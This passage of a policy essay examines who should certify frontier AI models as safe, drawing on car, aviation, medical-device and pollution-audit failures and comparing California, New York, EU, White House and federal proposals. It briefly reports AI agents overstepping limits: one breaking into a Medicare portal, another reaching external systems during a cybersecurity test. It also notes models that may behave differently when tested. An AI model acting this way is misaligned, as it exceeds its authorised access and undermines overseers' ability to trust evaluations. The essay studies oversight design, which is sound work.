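Certificates could also expire after a fixed period, or as soon as someone changes the model, its tools or its permissions. According to Blockport, OpenAI reviews its reports on models at least every six months and revises them when capabilities change. At METR's current doubling rate, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). An older model could become less safe even if the model itself stayed the same, because its users might connect it to better tools and attackers might use newer models to find its weaknesses.

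Repeated testing takes money and skilled people. Updates also weaken the statistical evidence, because after a significant change a developer cannot simply add the old failure-free trials to the new ones. A developer that released an update every month and wanted to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million each time might need 36 million trials a year. In practice it would have to argue that most updates were too small to matter, and somebody would have to check that argument.

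Something also has to happen when a certificate expires. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but a hospital that depends on it might then have to go back to booking appointments by hand. People could keep using their copies of an open-weight model after its certificate expired.

### Treating missing evidence as a reason not to release

A stricter reply is that a company should not release a model it cannot show to be safe enough. Companies have accepted versions of this rule. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

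This answers the objection because a company that cannot honestly sign keeps its model private, so nobody has to sign a false statement. But a law demanding proof that the risk of catastrophe was below one in 10,000 would probably stop every frontier release, even of models that are in fact safe.

Whether to give up a model's benefits to avoid a possible disaster depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. For example, a model might bring $50 billion in benefits but carry some chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. On these amounts alone, releasing it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1%. Current tests might not distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 5% chance. A government that gives extra weight to irreversible harm would refuse the release, and the public would lose the $50 billion in benefits if the true chance was 0.1%.

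A ban on release would also fail to prevent harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during internal use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test. To cover such cases, a government would have to require evidence before training continued, when developers know even less about what the finished model will do.

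OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers adopt a rule of this kind, partly because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

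## What happens when companies certify themselves

Someone would also have to decide whether a developer had passed. The developer knows its model best, but it also gains most from passing.

### The conflict of interest

Suppose a company knows that a certificate would be false. Signing it would bring in G, perhaps the profit from an earlier release. If somebody discovered the truth, which has probability d, the company would lose L in fines, damages and customers. For a company that cares only about money, signing pays if:

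G > d × L

If a company would gain $200 million from a false certificate and lose $1 billion if it were discovered, the false certificate pays unless the chance of discovery is at least 20%. A government can raise the penalty or the chance of discovery, or it can give the decision to someone who would not receive the gain.

A conflict of interest can also mislead people who don't intend to lie. Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test one time in five by chance. If the developer retests it after each of several small fixes that achieve nothing, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8^5). The developer's staff may sincerely believe that the last fix worked, and a certificate reporting only the final result would be accurate even though the model is still unsafe.

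Outside certification does not necessarily remove the conflict of interest. *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), an essay by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, cites the 2008 financial crisis and the opioid epidemic as warnings against self-regulation. But rating agencies paid by the sellers had approved many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the opioids. Who chooses and pays the certifier may therefore matter as well.

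| Arrangement | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The company | The company | US carmakers |
| Delegated certification | Company staff acting for the regulator | Mostly the company | Boeing 737 MAX |
| Hired auditor | An outside firm | The company | PIP breast implants |
| State approval | Officials | The state, sometimes using fees from companies | US drug approval |

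### US carmakers

Under a 1966 law, companies that sell cars in the United States certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without needing the government's approval first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints, and can order a recall.

This system shows self-certification at its best. A carmaker can start selling a model as soon as its own tests are finished, without waiting for an inspector. The engineers who designed the brakes probably know better than anyone how they might fail. If the certificate is false, the company cannot blame an official who approved the car. The standards specify details such as the speed of a crash test and the forces allowed on the dummy, so NHTSA can repeat the test and compare the results.

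The system works less well when a company hides a fault that the tests don't cover. General Motors (GM) engineers knew for about a decade that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM did not begin a recall until February 2014. It recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff had considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010, but the agency did not open one. In 2015, after these deaths, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case.

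Volkswagen cheated on a test that the regulator required. Carmakers test their own vehicles' emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues certificates based largely on those results. According to *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, Volkswagen certified that its diesel cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides. Its software detected when a car was being tested and switched on the pollution controls. AEI reports that some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road.

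Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, after the cars had been on sale for about five years. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. An AI developer that hasn't cheated could face a similar problem if its model behaves differently in tests than in use.

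### Boeing staff acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners in the United States, but it delegates some of the work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated, Good Morning America reports. A letter by the congressmen DeFazio and Larsen describes an "authorized representative" as a Boeing employee who may do work on the FAA's behalf. These representatives owe a duty to the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

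The delegated work included plans covering MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by its Democratic staff, explains that MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018, false readings from a sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people aboard. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing another 157 people.

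Boeing had information that might have led the FAA to question the design. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler notes that Boeing was not required to share this result with the FAA, and that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. DeFazio and Larsen allege that at least one representative was involved in a plan to play down the importance of MCAS to outsiders.

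The Department of Transportation's inspector general, which audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A serious weakness of delegation is that, after handing over most of the technical work, a regulator may no longer know enough to recognise which parts it should have kept.

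Delegation was only one of the causes identified in the House report. Others included Boeing's assumptions about pilots and pressure to keep up production. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". That could have happened even if government engineers had done all the work. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while maintaining an excellent safety record.

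In December 2020, Congress responded to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes with a law that required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more say over who could act on its behalf. For AI, a similar disclosure duty might be easier to introduce than a new inspectorate. A developer's staff could keep doing the tests, but the developer would have to send the regulator any result that contradicted its case that the system was safe, whether or not it thought the result important.

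### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, to assess its breast implants.

PIP's documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory several times but gave notice, which allowed staff to hide the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

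TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's design documents and quality control system. It had not certified that it had examined the implants, though patients could easily have assumed it had. A German patient who sued the firm argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or make surprise visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

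European rules now require unannounced visits at least once every five years. An AI auditor that sees only what a developer chooses to show it is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. The auditor could reduce the risk of being misled by choosing for itself which training records or test transcripts to read.

### The Gujarat trial

PIP deceived its auditor, but auditors may also prefer not to find problems. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

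Starting in 1996, Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

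The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
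- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also commissioned back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. For particulate matter, a kind of air pollution, auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit. In the back-checks, 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. It seems the auditors were inventing results that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

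Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system, which no longer chose and paid their auditors. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the result.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases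 where it was under one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the trial did not measure how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. If auditors had been randomly assigned without back-checks, they might have kept the higher fee and done no more work. Back-checks alone would have left them dependent on their clients. The trial lasted only two years, which is too short to rule out that auditors and back-checkers would eventually have colluded.

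The research persuaded the state. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the network that supported the research, reports that Gujarat introduced software in 2015 to assign auditors at random across the state.

### Competition among testers

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that competition can make auditors more lenient. The study covered 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private garages and other testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Drivers wanted a pass, and those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

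Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means roughly one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead.

Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, which makes it less likely that busy areas simply had better-maintained cars. Two further results point to cheating. Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring stations at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Competition raised pass rates for cars from model years up to 2000, on which mechanics could more easily erase evidence of faults, but had almost no effect on newer cars. Recently opened stations, which needed to win customers, responded most strongly to competition.

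Stricter standards may not help if testers remain lenient. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

A law that let AI developers choose among competing auditors could create the same pressure. It might be stronger in AI, because an auditor with three large clients could lose a third of its income by failing one of them, while a garage loses very little when one driver leaves. But a developer would have fewer auditors to choose from, and a well-known auditor would have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in concentrated markets, but think recent American experience with financial audits and credit ratings shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

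### Approval by the state

Government officials can refuse approval without losing a client. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of its safety instead of approving it. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had only a few cases, most of them caused by samples the company had given doctors for trials.

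If thalidomide had been safe, Kelsey's caution would have delayed a useful drug, and few people would have noticed. Officials generally have more to fear from approving a dangerous product than from delaying a good one, so they have a bias too, in favor of delay.

Regulators also approve products that turn out to be unsafe. The FAA's counterpart for drugs, the FDA, approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, largely on evidence from its manufacturer, Merck. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Companies may also influence officials more directly. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was recertifying the 737 MAX after its two crashes.

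*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI arguably has all these features. The comparison describes what governments do and does not measure which arrangement is safest, so it gives only modest support for state testing of AI.

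### Applying these lessons to AI

Carmakers' self-certification depends on being able to repeat a test and recall a product. A regulator could probably supervise minor updates to a hosted AI model in the same way. The developer would certify each update and release it at once, and the regulator would later repeat some of the tests. Speed is a strong argument for self-certification here, because if a developer changes its model every month, an annual audit would miss most of the versions people used.

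The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. In the formula above, L cannot exceed what the company owns, and a high chance of discovery helps little if people discover the fault through the disaster. These models need an outside check before release.

Gujarat's system would also need changes to work for AI. Its back-checks worked because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar results. An outsider could also repeat a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests. But two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a bonus for agreement might reward the one who followed the usual view. For such questions, reviewing the evaluators' reasoning would be better than paying them for matching conclusions.

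A regulator could introduce random assignment and central payment sooner, because neither requires a precise standard. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the regulator could choose the evaluator. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about each client, and a term of two or three years might suit AI.

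Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms would do most audits of security and management, and tests that need only ordinary access. They estimate that the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. Governments would have to compete with developers for many of these people. If they failed to hire enough, they might end up delegating the work back to the companies, as the FAA did.

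Regulators also need to act on accurate findings. If a regulator acted only when a model was extremely dangerous, a developer whose model narrowly failed would have little reason to fix it, like a Gujarat plant at 1.4 times the pollution limit.

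## Who signs and who checks under current AI rules

Early versions of California's SB 1047 came closer than any later American rule to making developers swear that their models were safe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. If so, the developer would have sent a new state office a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it would have had to meet a list of safety requirements and certify its compliance each year, also under penalty of perjury.

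Perjury requires knowing that a statement is false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Opponents still warned that the threat of prison would frighten engineers and start-ups, and a careful developer might well have hesitated to swear to something nobody knew how to test. In August 2024 Wiener replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones and dropped the new office. A senior officer of the company would still have signed an annual compliance statement for the state's attorney general, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. But the bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent serious harm, instead of the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier versions.

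For a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For the $140 million training run described earlier, the maximum would have been $14 million.

SB 1047 would also have placed separate duties on operators of computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. None of this required judging a model, so a cloud company could truthfully have certified that it had complied.

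The definition of a cluster was less successful. It covered only clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second each. A customer could use 10^26 operations to train a model in 100 days on 29,000 of these chips, and the operator would have had no duty unless officials measured capacity using the faster, less precise arithmetic that the chips can also do.

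Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

### State laws since the veto

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report led to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model, and larger developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.

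*Trust but Verify* describes an approach in which developers are trusted to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It does not require an outside audit or let officials stop a release. A developer also sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk and can change them, provided it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

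SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This makes publication a little like signing a certificate. But the company is only claiming to follow its own rules, which is easy if the rules are weak.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law doesn't include the prohibition. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

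Illinois has followed with SB 315. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, listed it as awaiting the governor's signature. By July, the sponsors of a federal bill were describing it, like the California and New York laws, as a state "frontier-safety" statute.

Californian lawmakers already want to go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December they introduced bills that include safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself. The bills introduced that day also cover independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

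### The European Union

Of these rules, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a signed safety certificate. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system complies with the Act. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself. A notified body, the kind of outside organisation that certified PIP's paperwork, must assess some biometric systems and many AI products that are also medical devices.

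If the scheduling agent in the hospital case counted as a system for emergency triage, the software firm would normally assess it and sign the declaration. The firm seems the right signer because it designed the agent, but nobody outside the firm would have to examine the agent before the hospital bought it. The declaration would also state only that the agent complies with the Act, which is not the same as stating that it is safe.

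The EU has no declaration of conformity for general-purpose models. Developers can show that they are meeting their duties by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance another way.

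Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release, which has to explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. This is closer to certification than anything in SB 53, though developers again choose most of the criteria. They should also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search and find nobody qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, developers could rely on the second exception quite often.

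The AI Office does not approve models in advance. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

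The idea for the accord seems to have come from Meta. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but neither company signed. The accord set no penalties and originally no dates.

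The companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
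| Minimum company standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

These dates correspond to four layers: technical controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and independent board members. The auditors will arrive a month before the companies must have any standards for them to check against. A company could also keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit is never finished, because there is no deadline for completing it.

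Still, the accord may make it harder for the six companies to argue that a compulsory audit is impractical, because they have publicly agreed that somebody outside should check their safety work.

### The adopted rules compared

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they declare | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Cost of a false or missing declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Developers, with a separate duty for cluster operators | Annual compliance, signed by a senior officer | An outside auditor | A court, if the attorney general sued | For a first violation involving serious harm or imminent danger, up to 10% of the computing cost |
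| SB 53 | Developers, mainly large ones | A safety framework and a report on each model | State officials, with no compulsory audit | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Much the same | An office in the state's financial regulator | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's provider | A signed declaration of conformity | Usually the provider | National authorities, who can order a withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
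| EU, most capable models | The model's provider | A report on why the risks are acceptable | The provider, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | The AI Office, which can order a withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Not yet specified | An auditor the company hires | The company | None |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California can under SB 53. The company in the earlier example would gain $200 million from a false certificate, so a single $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter it even if discovery were certain. If it had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. At that maximum, the expected fine would cancel the gain once the chance of discovery reached a third. This comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility that California would count several violations,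 which may matter more than the fine for a well-known developer.

### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had passed. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the evaluating and what happens if the evidence is missing.

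The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July with support from both parties (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to the new version. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

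The July version details how private verification might work. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish reports on its models. Larger developers would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside firm each year to audit whether they were following it. The largest, which *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates would be roughly five companies, would each have to retain a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted records at any time.

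The audit is a process certificate like those used in aviation. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as making a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The earlier example of a $50 billion benefit and a possible $5 trillion disaster requires the same judgment, and current tests may not be able to settle it.

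Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. So a verifier would have something to lose by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did once someone began repeating their readings. But it might also protect itself by listing every deficiency it could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

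A critical report would not automatically stop a release. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. The Secretary would have to justify the order at any hearing, so missing evidence would count against the government. If the safeguards were poor but disaster did not seem imminent, the regulator might demand corrections while people kept using the model. The developer could still face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, fines for a single violation would take 200 days to cancel out a gain of $200 million.

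The MONITOR Act would reverse this. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would also use independent verification organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Without the required evidence, the model would stay private. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. That suggests the government already has more say over releases than the text of the accord implies.

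The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy places the burden of proof on developers, arguing that they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

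The draft covers internal use, so it could have applied to the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. It also has a clause that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI's explanation that its models took actions it "did not intend" would be no defence under this clause, and might even help the claimant's case. The clause follows the argument from control fairly closely when one company both trains and runs the agent, but less closely when a hospital has given another developer's model too much freedom.

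Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate, they would grow 32-fold over those 18 months. Evaluators would then be applying the law to models very different from the ones its drafters had in mind.

### Anthropic's bill

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and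 promised to rewrite.

Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Involving a court has some merit, because an official who can stop a product worth billions of dollars may do so for political reasons. But in an emergency the government would have to collect evidence, much of it held by the developer, and persuade a judge while the model was still running.

| Proposal | Who checks | Who can stop a release | What happens if the evidence is missing |
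|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Auditors and licensed verifiers, retained by the developer | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The release goes ahead, perhaps with fines |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | The release waits |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce | The release probably waits for the tests |
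| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, in an emergency | The release goes ahead |

### Government or private evaluators

In a paper on an earlier draft of their legislation, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act favored private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same kinds of technology as the developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This is plausible, since a private firm can pay higher salaries and change its methods without a public consultation. But the agency that licenses the verifiers would need enough expertise to tell a good one from a bad one, and the FAA lost some of its expertise when it delegated so much of its work to Boeing.

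ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of campaign groups, focuses more on who sets the standards. The coalition wants the government to write binding rules and make independent audits compulsory. It would presumably consider even an excellent audit inadequate if the audit only checked a company against its own rules.

The two kinds of evaluator could also divide the work. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan by the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for continuous testing by both. A committee aide suggested that testing whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security experts, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. This division seems sensible because the government has secrets that private evaluators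 cannot see, and private groups have more practice with AI agents.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, but were still arguing about who would test the models, according to Stan (2026) in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.

Congress could also override the state laws. A June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER would have prevented states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.

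### How independent the checkers are

While Congress debates, leading developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

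Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff may see as much as bank examiners do, but the examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change what it does. METR has no such power and depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Even a narrow right to redact can matter a lot if the few redacted pages contain the best evidence, as they did in METR's October assessment.

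OpenAI announced similar agreements in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. During a two-month delay, a developer could release the model and start on the next one.

METR is on both lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. People also move between evaluators, policy groups and developers. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. Financial ties can be less obvious. Anthropic took part in a 2025 funding round for Goodfire, which now assesses one of Anthropic's main competitors. The July version of FRONTIER would prohibit a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other,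 so Goodfire probably could not have audited Anthropic, but on its face the rule would not stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI. It also would not prevent a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them. At higher levels, they have more access and time and examine more of the organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest, checking is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

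By these standards, METR's access at Anthropic is probably well above the baseline, but it is doubtful that six people could uncover a determined deception by a large company. The auditors that the accord's signatories hire in December could be at any level, or below the first. It would help if companies had to state the level when they announce an audit, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean two weeks of interviews or a year of work inside the company.

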